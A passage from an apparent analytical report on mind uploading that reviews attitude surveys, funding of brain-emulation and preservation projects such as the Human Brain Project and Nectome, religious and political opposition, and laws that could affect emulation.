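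The simple correlation between Machiavellianism and approval was also small, at 0.18, and close to the 0.15 for psychopathy. If Machiavellianism and approval both follow bell curves, about 56 per cent of the more Machiavellian half of a population would be in the more approving half, compared with 44 per cent of the less Machiavellian half. For sexual disgust, the same calculation gives about 40 per cent of the more easily disgusted half and 60 per cent of the less easily disgusted half. Some of the Machiavellianism items, such as "Most people can be manipulated", could also appeal to someone who is merely cynical.

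Approval had a correlation of 0.26 with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Participants rated how "acceptable" twelve grim acts were, such as pushing a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save five workmen, and later rated Henry's decision in the same terms. The link may reflect a shared moral outlook, but the method could have produced some of it, because people who are generally slow to condemn would score high on both.

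Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that the results support the safety writers' concern. But they asked participants whether Henry had done wrong. Only one of the nine questions, on how appealing his decision was, comes close to measuring whether participants would like to do the same, and none covers what they would do with the power.

### China and Dubai

No other group seems to have repeated the Henry experiments. Studies from outside Europe and North America use different questions, and some of their results do not match the Helsinki findings.

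For *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality* (2025), Mou, Lan and Lu surveyed 462 Chinese adults in 2023, with an average age of 24. Participants read a definition of digital immortality as the transfer of consciousness and memories to a computer, illustrated with a scene from the film *The Wandering Earth II*. They then rated the idea on pairs of adjectives such as "useless" and "useful".

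The team grouped participants by how often they used virtual reality, chatbots, video games and virtual characters such as online idols. The 89 people who used a wide range of these gave an average rating of 5.14 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for those who mainly played games and 4.28 for those who used little of any. The most accepting group had the smallest share of atheists (54 per cent, against 71 per cent of the gamers) and scored highest on spirituality and on Buddhist and Daoist beliefs. Fear of death did not differ significantly between the groups.

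The study by Mou and colleagues does not establish that religion works differently in China, where belief in rebirth might make a change of body seem less strange. It compared groups of media users, not believers with non-believers. The most accepting group also had the highest average on all nine personality and belief scales, including fear of death and neuroticism, so some of its members may simply have given high ratings to everything. The study's adjectives measure whether the technology seems useful or exciting, and a person could find it so and still think it immoral.

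Their most useful finding came when they asked participants to imagine four futures and describe their feelings. About two thirds reacted negatively to living forever in the body, while 38.5 per cent reacted negatively to digital immortality and 27.8 per cent positively. Digital immortality came straight after bodily immortality in the questionnaire, so it may have seemed better by contrast. Still, many people evidently dislike the idea of endless life, regardless of their views on computers.

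Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement*, surveyed 1,001 Dubai residents in late 2024 and early 2025. They asked whether robots and virtual bodies controlled by a person should serve sixteen purposes in an ideal future Dubai. Becoming immortal by transferring consciousness to a robot or virtual body came last, with 34.9 per cent in favour, 35.2 per cent against and the rest neutral. Someone who wanted a longer life but not an endless one might well have disagreed.

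Aymerich-Franch and colleagues attribute the result to ethical, philosophical and possibly religious concerns, but they did not ask participants for their reasons. They recruited similar numbers from six communities, including Emiratis, South Asians and Westerners, and recorded each person's religion, but published only the combined percentages. A breakdown by religion would show whether religious people outside the United States also object to uploading.

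### From disapproval to resistance

If the Helsinki results are a guide, people who value purity, are easily disgusted by sex, believe in an afterlife and seldom read science fiction would be the most likely to resist uploading. Religious people in the United States would also be more likely to resist it. These are only tendencies, and even in the library studies the measured traits did not account for most of the differences between people. The participants were also volunteers, drawn from library visitors, student associations and online panels.

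Disapproving of a character in a story is also very different from opposing a policy. No participants judged a research budget, a clinic's licence or a proposed law. The group asked whether the law should allow what Henry did, and the American study included a statement that scientists who make progress with such technologies should be rewarded, but the papers report only averages across all the items.

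## Funding records and case histories

In 2018 the University of Helsinki's press release about the Henry Willington studies, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading*, stated that uploading was "currently receiving billions in funding". The press release seems to have inflated the research paper's figure and applied it to uploading itself. In the paper's abstract, Laakasuo and colleagues wrote that "similar technological developments" had received significant funding in the European Union, and near the end they wrote that the EU was funding "these technologies" with over one billion euros.

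The paper gives no source for the billion. The figure almost certainly refers to the Human Brain Project, the only European brain programme with a headline budget of that size. The paper's main example of progress, a digital copy of a piece of rat brain, came from the related Blue Brain Project. The paper cites news stories in ScienceAlert and the Daily Mail as evidence that Silicon Valley companies were developing uploading.

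### Money for uploading and for the fields it would need

Emulation would require connectomes, recordings of living brains, simulation software and probably some of the electronics used in brain implants. Governments and investors fund all of these for other reasons. The table lists some of the larger sums and, for comparison, the funding of Nectome, a company that hopes its customers will one day be uploaded.

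| What the money was for | Sum | When |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving brains for later uploading (Nectome) | About $2 million in grants and investment | By 2018 |
| Mapping and recording a cubic millimetre of mouse brain (MICrONS) | About $100 million | From 2016 |
| First steps towards a map of a whole mouse brain (US National Institutes of Health) | About $150 million | Five years from 2023 |
| Brain simulation, atlases, computing and medical data (Human Brain Project) | €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million | 2013 to 2023 |
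| Brain implants (one funding round by Neuralink) | $650 million | June 2025 |
| All basic neuroscience worldwide | About $8 billion | The ten years to 2025 |

The last figure is an estimate by Schons that excludes medical research on the brain. He points out that Apple spent about 25 times as much on research and development over a similar period.

MICrONS, for example, produced data useful for emulation, although emulation was not its goal. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, paid for the project, hoping to learn how the brain computes and to improve AI. Most of the money went to the connectome. Anyone who wants to emulate a mouse can now use the data, but IARPA could fund the project without believing that emulation would ever work.

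The BRAIN Initiative is the strongest evidence for the claim of "billions" in funding. The US government began it in 2013 to develop better tools for recording and mapping brains, and in 2016 Congress promised it about $1.5 billion over ten years on top of its ordinary budget. Its stated purpose is to understand the brain and treat its disorders.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, is a more mixed case. Musk said in 2020 that people would eventually be able to save their memories and perhaps download them into a new body or a robot. But the company's trials aim to let paralysed people control a computer by thought, and investors can hope to profit from that without sharing his belief. The implant also has only about a thousand electrodes, far too few to record a whole brain.

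Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and that the total is probably below 5,000 if it includes people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. The field was probably smaller in 2018. At a rough $200,000 a year per person for salary and equipment, the narrow group would cost at most $100 million a year and the wide group at most $1 billion. The wide group could spend billions within a few years, but most of its members would be studying flies and mice, or building microscopes and software.

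The press release was wrong about both the amount and the purpose of the funding. Even the Human Brain Project had not received a billion euros by then. By the spring of 2018 the European Commission had signed agreements worth about €230 million for the project, and much of this was for medical databases, brain atlases and computer chips. Funding given specifically for uploading probably totaled a few million dollars.

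### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, began the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate part of a rodent's brain in biological detail on an IBM supercomputer. In a 2009 TED talk, he said that building a human brain was not impossible and that he and his colleagues could do it within ten years.

In January 2013 the European Commission chose two "flagship" research programmes, one on graphene and the other the Human Brain Project, which Markram led. Each was to cost about €1 billion over ten years, with about half coming from the Commission and the rest from member states and the participating institutions. The Human Brain Project proposed to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer, pool hospital data on brain diseases, and develop chips that work more like neurons. The simulation was to represent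 the human brain in general, so even complete success would not have copied any particular person.

Before the award, many neuroscientists objected that a detailed simulation was premature because nobody yet understood how the parts of a brain work together, and some laboratories refused to join. The Commission funded the project anyway, which shows that a small group with a confident forecast can win a very large sum even when many experts in the field are sceptical.

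The dispute became public after the project's leaders changed the plan for its next phase in the spring of 2014. They dropped the cognitive neuroscience section, which studied how the brain produces abilities such as language and memory, and with it 18 laboratories. On 7 July more than 150 neuroscientists published an open letter to the Commission, arguing that the project was too narrow, badly managed and likely to miss its goals. Several hundred more signed it in the following weeks. About €100 million a year was at stake, half from the Commission and half mainly from national funding bodies.

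The signatories wanted independent reviewers to examine both the science and the management before the Commission renewed the funding. If that didn't happen, they wanted the Commission and the member states to move the money into general neuroscience grants. They also pledged not to apply for the project's partner funding if the Commission ignored them. This pledge gave the letter much of its force, because half of the budget was supposed to come through partner projects, which needed willing laboratories.

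The project appointed a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, who chaired the Jülich research centre in Germany. His committee reported in March 2015 and agreed with most of the criticism. It found that the project's leaders had damaged the project's credibility by raising unrealistic expectations, especially about simulating the whole brain. It also found that Markram's institute had too much control, because it coordinated the project, ran parts of it and received some of the money. The committee recommended bringing cognitive neuroscience back and moving the management to an independent body.

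Most of this happened. The project's board dissolved the three-person executive committee that included Markram. Cognitive and systems neuroscience returned to the programme. Katrin Amunts, a German neuroscientist who maps the human brain in detail, led the scientific side from 2016. The project put more effort into shared tools and data, which became a research service called EBRAINS.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a cell-by-cell simulation of a human brain. It cost €607 million rather than the planned €1 billion. Its researchers published thousands of papers, mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions, and built two large computers with brain-like circuits. They also built models of individual epilepsy patients' brains that could help surgeons decide where to operate. The EU gave EBRAINS, the project's digital research infrastructure, a further €38 million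 to continue until 2026.

Blue Brain, which had its own Swiss funding, ended in December 2024. Its best-known result was a 2015 simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a tiny piece of rat cortex. It later modelled 4.2 million neurons, which Schons says is less than a tenth of the rat's brain. He writes that the project produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

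The neuroscientists' open letter about the Human Brain Project is the best-documented case of expert opinion redirecting money that might have led towards emulation. The signatories objected that Markram's team was trying to build a simulation too soon, with too few kinds of neuroscience, and under managers who mostly oversaw themselves. They were not objecting to uploading, and a signatory could have expected a human emulation by 2125, the median date in the later survey of neuroscientists.

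The letter changed who ran the project and what the money paid for. It is unclear whether it also reduced the total. The final cost was almost €400 million below the headline figure, but that figure had always depended on contributions that nobody had yet promised. The EU contributed €406 million, about a fifth less than half a billion. The dispute and later budgets may each explain some of the shortfall.

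The signatories also had an interest in the outcome, because they could have won some of the grants they wanted the Commission to fund instead. Marquardt's committee confirmed much of their criticism, but the dispute was still partly about money. It is hard to imagine hundreds of neuroscientists organising against a simulation project that did not compete with them for funding.

The letter was also not a survey. Its signatories were a few per cent of the field, since more than 20,000 scientists belong to European neuroscience societies, and nobody measured what the rest thought. The letter worked because its signatories included prominent people and agreed on what they wanted, and because the Commission was about to review the project. The project's leaders could have ignored a poll more easily if it had found the same discontent with no boycott behind it.

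### Nectome

The sums involving Nectome are about three hundred times smaller, but they relate much more directly to uploading. The company develops aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. In 2018 it said it hoped that "within the century" someone might digitise a preserved brain and use the information to recreate the person's mind.

Nectome received roughly $2.3 million in early money from several sources. The US National Institute of Mental Health gave it about $960,000 for research on preserving and imaging whole brains. The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded it an $80,000 prize for preserving the connections in a pig's brain. Investors put in about $1 million, including the standard $120,000 from Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains new companies. Around 25 people also paid refundable deposits of $10,000 each, totalling about $250,000, to join a waiting list.

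The prize is the clearest case of a belief about uploading affecting funding. Kenneth Hayworth, the neuroscientist who heads the foundation, thought that the first human upload was at least 50 years away and that uploading would take 100 years to become routine, but that failing to pursue the research would be unethical. In Mindful's *Would You Upload Your Brain to the Cloud?*, he compared losing the memories of the last Holocaust survivors to burning the library of Alexandria again. Someone with these views has reason to pay for preservation now, even if uploading is a century away, because preserved brains can be stored until then.

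The federal grant was for preserving brain tissue, and it does not imply that the agency believed in uploading. Scientists who map brains need large brains in good condition, so the research could be worthwhile even if uploading never happens. The application mentioned a commercial opportunity in brain preservation, including for drug research. Mindful's article nonetheless uses the grant to persuade readers not to dismiss uploading as "sci-fi nonsense".

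Deposits are weaker evidence of belief than they look. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* describes the refundable $10,000 that Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, paid in 2018, when he was president of Y Combinator, which had invested in Nectome. Altman told MIT Technology Review that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud, so his belief is on record. But a refundable deposit of that size costs a rich person only the interest, perhaps $500 a year, and a person might pay that for a small chance of survival or to support a company they had already backed.

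MIT Technology Review broke the story in March 2018 and reported that Nectome's procedure was "100 percent fatal". The chemicals have to reach the brain before it deteriorates, and the company's co-founder had said that the procedure would feel to the patient the same as doctor-assisted suicide. Hayworth complained that the press then ignored the science and treated preservation as a form of euthanasia. According to Mindful, someone dying naturally could instead have a preservation team standing by.

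Neuroscientists criticised Nectome's plan. Michael Hendricks of McGill University thought it arrogant to expect future generations to look after banks of brains. Sten Linnarsson of the Karolinska Institute called the company's basic proposition false. He also argued that MIT's involvement gave Nectome credibility, which made it more likely that people would kill themselves to have their brains preserved.

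About a third of the federal grant was paying for work in the laboratory of Edward Boyden, an MIT neuroscientist who develops methods for imaging brain tissue. In early April, within three weeks of the first story, MIT announced that it would end the contract, citing the scientific premises of Nectome's commercial plans and some of its public statements. MIT said neuroscience was not advanced enough to establish whether any method preserves all the kinds of molecules involved in memory and the mind. Nectome replied that it would be irresponsible to rush into preserving people before experts had validated the method.

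Expert criticism stopped some funding within weeks. The amount was at most about $320,000, and probably less because some of the work was already done. MIT also seems to have been protecting its reputation. Probably nobody would have objected if Boyden's laboratory had continued the same research on animal brains for a company that never mentioned dying customers.

Linnarsson's view was also stronger than the opinion researchers later measured. Many of the neuroscientists in the memory survey thought the idea unlikely, but few would have called it simply false. The survey did not cover ethics, so many respondents might still have agreed with MIT's decision. Their answers were much closer to MIT's own statement, which said only that nobody knew.

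According to *Afterlife*, a Formosa Deportiva article on the preservation industry, Nectome had still not provided the service Altman had signed up for by 2026. The article nevertheless lists the company among about half a dozen that offer to preserve brains or bodies. Nectome's goal was still a method that would keep every neuron and synapse in place for a hundred years or more. IBTimes UK mentions a recent study in which scientists preserved mammal brains in almost perfect structural detail. This is progress only on preservation, the first step, since nobody has yet read a memory from a brain preserved this way.

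Customers of older preservation companies have spent more than Nectome's depositors. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan, founded in 1976, charges $28,000 to $45,000 and stores more than 250 people. If they had all paid today's lowest price, the total would be about $7 million over half a century. Many of them presumably hoped that future doctors would repair their bodies, as the institute describes, so their spending is evidence that they believed in revival, but not necessarily in uploading.

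### The 2045 Initiative

Dmitry Itskov, a Russian internet entrepreneur, stated his belief in uploading more plainly than any other donor. He founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 to make people immortal by the middle of the century, and he paid for its early work himself. He published a timetable with four stages:

1. By about 2020, a person would control a humanlike robot by thought.
2. By about 2025, surgeons would move the brain of a dying person into such a robot.
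3. By about 2035, an artificial brain would take over the person's personality.
4. By 2045, people would live in bodies made of something like a hologram.

The initiative held congresses in Moscow in 2012 and New York in 2013, where scientists and religious leaders spoke. In 2012 Itskov also wrote an open letter asking the people on Forbes magazine's list of billionaires to invest in immortality. No public commitment on the scale he wanted seems to have followed.

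The first two dates have passed. Paralysed people have moved robotic arms with brain implants, but university laboratories and companies such as Neuralink did that work. Nobody has moved a human brain into a machine. The initiative's most lasting product may be its talks. Carboncopies, a brain emulation charity, lists the proceedings of a Global Future 2045 congress on its website. Itskov believed in uploading and spent money because of it, but mostly on publicity and conferences. A laboratory that wanted to map a brain would have got far more money from a programme like MICrONS, whose funders had no interest in immortality.

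### Eon Systems and the emulation report

Eon Systems, whose chief executive called its virtual fly an upload, is harder to assess. It is a public benefit corporation, an American company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Private companies in the United States have to disclose little about their fundraising beyond the amount, the date and the names of their directors, and investors need not give reasons. Even a complete list of Eon's backers would not show whether they expected uploads, better AI or a profitable imaging business.

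The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* discloses more about its funding. Its cover credits the Fieldcrest Foundation, while project lead Schons lists Fieldcrest Ventures, MxSchons GmbH and the Foresight Institute as funders on his website. MxSchons GmbH is his company, and the Foresight Institute hosted the 2023 workshop on emulation, so at least part of the money came from people who already wanted emulation to succeed.

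In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons says he began the work mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He thought AI systems might act more in line with human values if developers could build them from human brains. He has since become less sure because AI is developing so quickly, and he now puts more weight on using brain models in science and mental health research. Survival after death was not among his original reasons, and the report deliberately leaves out consciousness and the preservation of personality.

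Zanichelli and colleagues wrote the report partly to attract money from funders. They recommend long-term support for specialised start-ups and for "focused research organizations", which are non-profits that pursue one technical goal for about five years. They argue that working emulations of small animals would help to justify the much larger investments needed to emulate a mammal. In a separate guide, Schons asks for less than $5 million for field-building, between $5 million and $50 million to automate the checking of brain maps, and a further $50 million to $100 million to find out whether software can infer a neuron's activity from its structure. These sums are proposals, and adding them up would repeat the mistake in the Helsinki press release.

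The field has fewer than 500 people, so they often have several roles. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, is one of the report's five writers, and its acknowledgements include both Hayworth and McKenzie, the researcher who helped run the surveys of neuroscientists and doctors. It would be difficult to write a competent report without such people. But an investor who read the report, Eon's announcement and a survey might think that three independent groups had reached similar conclusions.

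### Stanford's digital brain

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project. The main donors are the billionaire venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary, with further money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford declined to disclose the amount, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

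The team plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. The researchers will use a powerful form of functional MRI and a wearable helmet that detects the magnetic fields of active neurons. Functional MRI tracks blood flow, which shows where activity occurs but changes too slowly to show exactly when. The helmet can time activity to within a few milliseconds but is poor at showing where it occurs. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, reported that the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants.

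The team will then use the recordings to train a foundation model, a large neural network that learns general patterns from a great deal of data, as language models learn from text. The model would predict how a brain responds to a film, a memory task or a treatment. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists the project's goals as faster neuroscience research and better care for people with brain disorders. Daniel Yamins, a psychologist and computer scientist on the project, told Chan that the team wants to know where to intervene in a diseased brain to return it to health.

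Neither goal requires a copy of any particular person, and the scanners could not produce one. Schons estimates that functional MRI divides the brain into about a million boxes, or some 86,000 neurons per box. Following single neurons would take about a hundred million times as many boxes. Zanichelli and colleagues give such methods only limited coverage in their report because the methods lack the detail that emulation needs.

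The institute's answer to this is what it calls the super-resolution modelling hypothesis. A model that must match both kinds of scan and the participants' behaviour at once might have to represent brain activity in more detail than either scanner provides. The institute proposes that this detail could rival what electrodes inside the brain would show. The team intends to test its model against recordings that it did not use in training, other groups' data and simpler models. Success would show that the model predicts scans well, but not that its detailed picture is correct, because more than one pattern of activity among 86,000 neurons can produce the same scan.

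The Transmitter's report on the launch included questions about whether the project has scientific value and whether it can work. Nine days later, The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) described a wider disagreement. Meta, Neuralink and others have also released or begun building foundation models of human or mouse brains in 2026, and several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that the models will keep improving as the data grow. Bing Wen Brunton, whose "digital sphinx" cast doubt on Eon's fly, and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

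Prediction without explanation could still help a doctor choose where to stimulate a patient's brain. The missing explanation is a more serious problem for emulation, because a network that has only learned to predict scans is just a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

News reports have called the Stanford model a "digital twin", which makes it easy to mistake for uploading. In the University of Warwick's *how close are we to a digital twin human brain*, AI researcher Ruohan Zhang argues that a digital twin has to represent a specific person and stay linked to that person's brain through data. By that definition, a model trained on about 100 people is not yet anyone's twin, although the researchers could try to adapt it to individual patients. Nothing in the project's stated aims suggests that its donors paid for uploading, and counting their gift as uploading money in a future press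 release would repeat the 2018 error.

### Who paid for the surveys and who cites them

Some people with beliefs about uploading have also funded research that measures such beliefs. CryoDAO, the association that funded the survey of neuroscientists, supports research on preservation. Payments to that survey's 312 respondents totaled about $8,000 if all of them received the full amount. The 334 doctors in the later survey received a total of between about $9,400 and $14,400. A single microscope for mapping brains costs far more than either total, though these figures exclude salaries and any fee to the company that recruited the doctors.

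The Helsinki studies had no such sponsor. The Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation, a Finnish charity, gave the group a grant to study moral relations between people and AI. The foundation and the Academy of Finland, a public research funder, also paid for the 2021 study. These grants paid psychologists to study moral judgement, and none of the money was for building an upload. The group did have some contact with people who took uploading seriously, since Kaj Sotala of the Foundational Research Institute, which works on reducing suffering in the far future, wrote the first draft of the story about Henry Willington.

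A survey grant from CryoDAO shows that the group's members thought opinion mattered, but not that the opinions affected any later funding. Showing such an effect would require a funder who cited a survey result as a reason for a decision, or who changed a decision after reading one.

Advocates have used the results to win support. The online post mentioned earlier, for example, treats the neuroscientists' answers as a substantial probability that preservation works. *Afterlife* is an example from outside the field. It describes Altman's deposit and remarks that reviving preserved brains sounds like science fiction, then introduces the survey of doctors with the word "Yet". It reports the doctors' median estimate and the share who found revival plausible, then raises the question of whether people should take the industry seriously. That passage leaves out the larger share who found revival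 implausible.

A survey can help advocates even if its numbers are low. Before 2024, a sceptic could say that no serious scientist believed in preservation, and a company could name only a few supporters in reply. With the medians from the two surveys, the company can reply that experts consider the outcome possible, although both surveys assumed ideal preservation.

The surveys came too late to have influenced most of the funding described here. The survey of neuroscientists began in August 2024. By then the Human Brain Project had finished, MIT had ended its ties with Nectome six years earlier, and the first date in Itskov's timetable had passed. Stanford's project came later, but its team attributes it to advances in machine learning and brain scanning. The surveys are more likely to have influenced smaller decisions that leave no public record, such as whether a dying person signs a contract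 or a doctor agrees to help.

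## Opposition, law and studies of whether opinion moves research money

Funding records show almost no sign of influence from surveys, but organised opponents could still cut off money for uploading by persuading governments to refuse it or criminalise the work. Churches, bioethicists, disability scholars and political campaigners all object to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. They have said a lot about AI companies, brain implants and embryo screening, but very little about copying brains into computers.

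### Religious teaching

The Catholic Church has published one of the most detailed cases against transhumanism. In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI. In it they object to judging intelligence only by the tasks a system can perform. They hold that human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body and relationships, so matching a person's output does not give a machine a mind like a person's. A Catholic who agrees has to reject functionalism, which about a third of the neuroscientists in the Navarra survey accepted.

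The International Theological Commission, a group of scholars who advise the Vatican, published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* in March 2026 with Pope Leo XIV's approval. The commission calls the search for immortality through technology "both naive and arrogant". Its main objection to transhumanism is that escaping the body would not save anyone, because in Catholic teaching the soul is what organises matter into a living body, and believers hope for that body's resurrection. It compares transhumanism to Gnosticism, a group of ancient movements that sought to free people from the material world. It comes close to discussing uploading when it warns that people may start to see self-awareness as information "to be transferred to digital media" that last longer than flesh.

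Other objections in the document do not depend on Christian doctrine. The commission fears a split between a superior humanity, enhanced to the point of immortality, and a "primitive" one left to die out. It also argues that transhumanism distracts people from urgent problems and diverts resources from those who are suffering. It gives no figures, and the few million dollars spent on uploading are a tiny fraction of the roughly $47 billion the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on medical research in 2024. The complaint applies more strongly to AI companies, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

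The commission welcomes medical progress and asks how far people may enhance themselves while still aiming at the good of the human being. Pope Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed on 25 May. According to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), he warned that AI could widen inequality, weaken democracy and undermine what it means to be human, and he criticised the power of the big technology companies.

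Some transhumanists reply on religious grounds. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, think that God may use human technology to raise the dead, and a Christian Transhumanist Association holds similar views about the renewal of creation. Secular transhumanists answer that people accept death out of habit, not wisdom. Bostrom's 2005 fable describes a kingdom that feeds thousands of people a day to a dragon while its moralists explain why this is natural and good. About 150,000 people die each day, roughly two thirds of them from causes linked to ageing, so transhumanists think research against ageing is a response to urgent suffering. The fable is a good reply to the charge of distraction, but it does not address the commission's point about the body, because the villagers keep their bodies after the dragon is killed and uploaded people would not.

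### Dignity, inequality and disability

Secular critics have mostly worried about equality. In 2004 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama named transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. He argued that equal rights rest on the belief that all people share a human essence, and that if some people change theirs, the rest may lose their claim to equal treatment. Bostrom replied that societies have repeatedly extended rights to people they once thought fundamentally different, and that a decent society could protect both modified and unmodified people. Both views have some historical support, since societies did extend those rights, but doing so took centuries and often a war.

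The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, argued in 2003 that people without a natural end to their lives might lose their sense of urgency and their interest in raising a new generation. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord answer arguments of this type by asking critics who think longer lives would be worse whether shorter lives would be better. A critic who says no has to explain why the present length is the best one. This test works well for a quantity such as lifespan, but it is much less useful for uploading, because living in a computer is not a larger amount of anything people already have.

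The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that transhumanism descends from twentieth-century eugenics, and that rich believers with the same ideals now finance the race to build general AI. They are partly right about the lineage, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the term in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Transhumanists reply that eugenicists used the state to control other people's reproduction, while they defend each person's choice about their own body.

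Disability scholars doubt that individual choice is enough. In a 2016 book, the philosopher Melinda Hall argued that transhumanists use disabled bodies as their standard example of what has gone wrong, and expect individuals to alter themselves when society could change instead. Sandberg had anticipated part of this argument in a 2001 essay on "morphological freedom", the right to change one's body or leave it alone. He argued that this right would protect disabled people from pressure to become normal. It would protect them from legal pressure, but would not help much if employers came to expect workers to have implants.

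Disability-rights opposition to assisted suicide could soon affect uploading. Not Dead Yet, an American disability-rights group, has campaigned since 1996 against legalising assisted suicide, which it believes puts disabled people in danger. Two thirds of the doctors surveyed in 2025 would legalise brain preservation after an assisted death. Any company that tried to offer this would probably face opposition from campaigners against assisted dying.

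### Political campaigns

Campaigners have taken the complaint about billionaires to a much larger audience. The best known on the American right is Joe Allen, who worked on concert lighting and sound before joining Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room*. Gold (2026), in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, reported that Allen spoke in March to several hundred people at First Baptist Church in Dallas and told them that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a "religion of AI".

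In a talk described in Blaze Media's *'The Emperor vs. the Twink'*, Allen focused on Elon Musk and Sam Altman, arguing that both are working towards a future in which people merge with machines or get left behind. He cited Musk's Neuralink, which he thinks sold itself as a medical company while planning implants for hundreds of millions of healthy people, and Merge Labs, an Altman-backed company that wants to read brain activity with ultrasound. He called Altman's investment in embryo screening "sanitized eugenics", a criticism close to the one Gebru and Torres make from the left.

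Transhumanists usually answer that new technology starts out expensive and becomes cheap, as mobile phones did. This argument is plausible for implants that factories can mass-produce, but weaker for emulation, which djbinder estimated would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. Prices would have to fall by a factor of thousands before an ordinary family could afford to keep an emulation of a dead relative running.

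By September 2026 the campaign against AI companies had crossed party lines. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, reported that Bannon would share an event with Senator Bernie Sanders and Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic. Sanders also attacked "AI oligarchs" in a statement from his office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

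It is harder to tell how many people would turn out. A group called Humans First organised protests across the United States on 18 July 2026 against new data centres. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) cites Fox News's finding that few people came to five of the protests. Townhall is a conservative site that wanted to discredit the group, so its account needs some caution. According to Gold, the public's complaints concern jobs, electricity bills, mental health and pollution.

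No protest against mind uploading itself seems to have taken place. The closest case is the criticism from neuroscientists that led MIT to end its contract with Nectome.

### What the laws would reach

No legislature appears to have passed a law aimed at mind uploading, but several laws and bills would affect some part of the procedure or its result.

| Law or bill | What it controls | Effect on emulation |
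|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment (2021) | Protects brain activity and information drawn from it | No mention; would cover recordings from a living brain |
| Colorado and California privacy laws (2024) | Data from measuring a person's nervous system | No mention; probably misses scans of dead tissue |
| Wisconsin's microchip law (2006) and similar state laws | Forcing someone to have a microchip implant | None, since voluntary implants stay legal |
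| US medical device rules | Safety and effectiveness of implants | Would cover devices for gradual uploading, but not the finished copy |
| Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) personhood laws | Bar legal personhood for AI | No mention; depends on whether an upload counts as AI |
| British Columbia's funeral services law | Bans selling preservation on the expectation of resuscitation | No mention; could reach brain preservation |
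| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026 bill) | Building, owning or funding certain AI | No mention in the sponsors' summary; could reach some emulations |

Chile was the first country to put "neurorights", protections for the brain and its data, in its constitution. Its Supreme Court applied them in 2023 when it ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain waves, to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California instead extended their consumer privacy laws to neural data, which both define as information produced by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. A preserved brain has no activity, so an electron-microscope map of one would probably fall outside the definition, although it might hold far more about the person than any headset could record. The definition would cover the recordings of brain activity that many neuroscientists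 want before preservation.

Idaho and Utah deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals and inanimate objects. Their legislators were as concerned with campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals as with software. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further, declaring AI systems non-sentient and denying them personhood, marriage and property. Its definition of AI includes software that simulates humanlike cognitive functions, a description that fits emulations. Such laws would not stop research, but they would remove much of the reason for customers to pay for uploading, because an uploaded customer would own nothing and would probably be someone else's property.

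British Columbia's law comes closest to restricting the uploading business. It forbids selling an arrangement to preserve human remains, by cryonics or any other means, on the expectation of resuscitating them. A company that promised only to make a digital copy could argue that it was not resuscitating remains, but nobody seems to have tested this argument in court. French funeral rules allow only burial or cremation, and in 2006 the country's highest administrative court refused to let a family keep a father's frozen body.

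The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could cover some mind uploads, depending on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as an AI system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A faithful emulation of one ordinary person might meet that definition if it counted as an AI system, because it would match human performance at nearly everything. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the definition in the bill as introduced required a system to exceed human performance across most domains, or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This would exclude an emulation running at normal speed but might include one running many times faster.

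The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion article. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A thousand emulations of a good AI researcher would clearly have it. The article's concern is instead that the sponsors have described existing AI models in the same terms, so the ban would already apply to those models.

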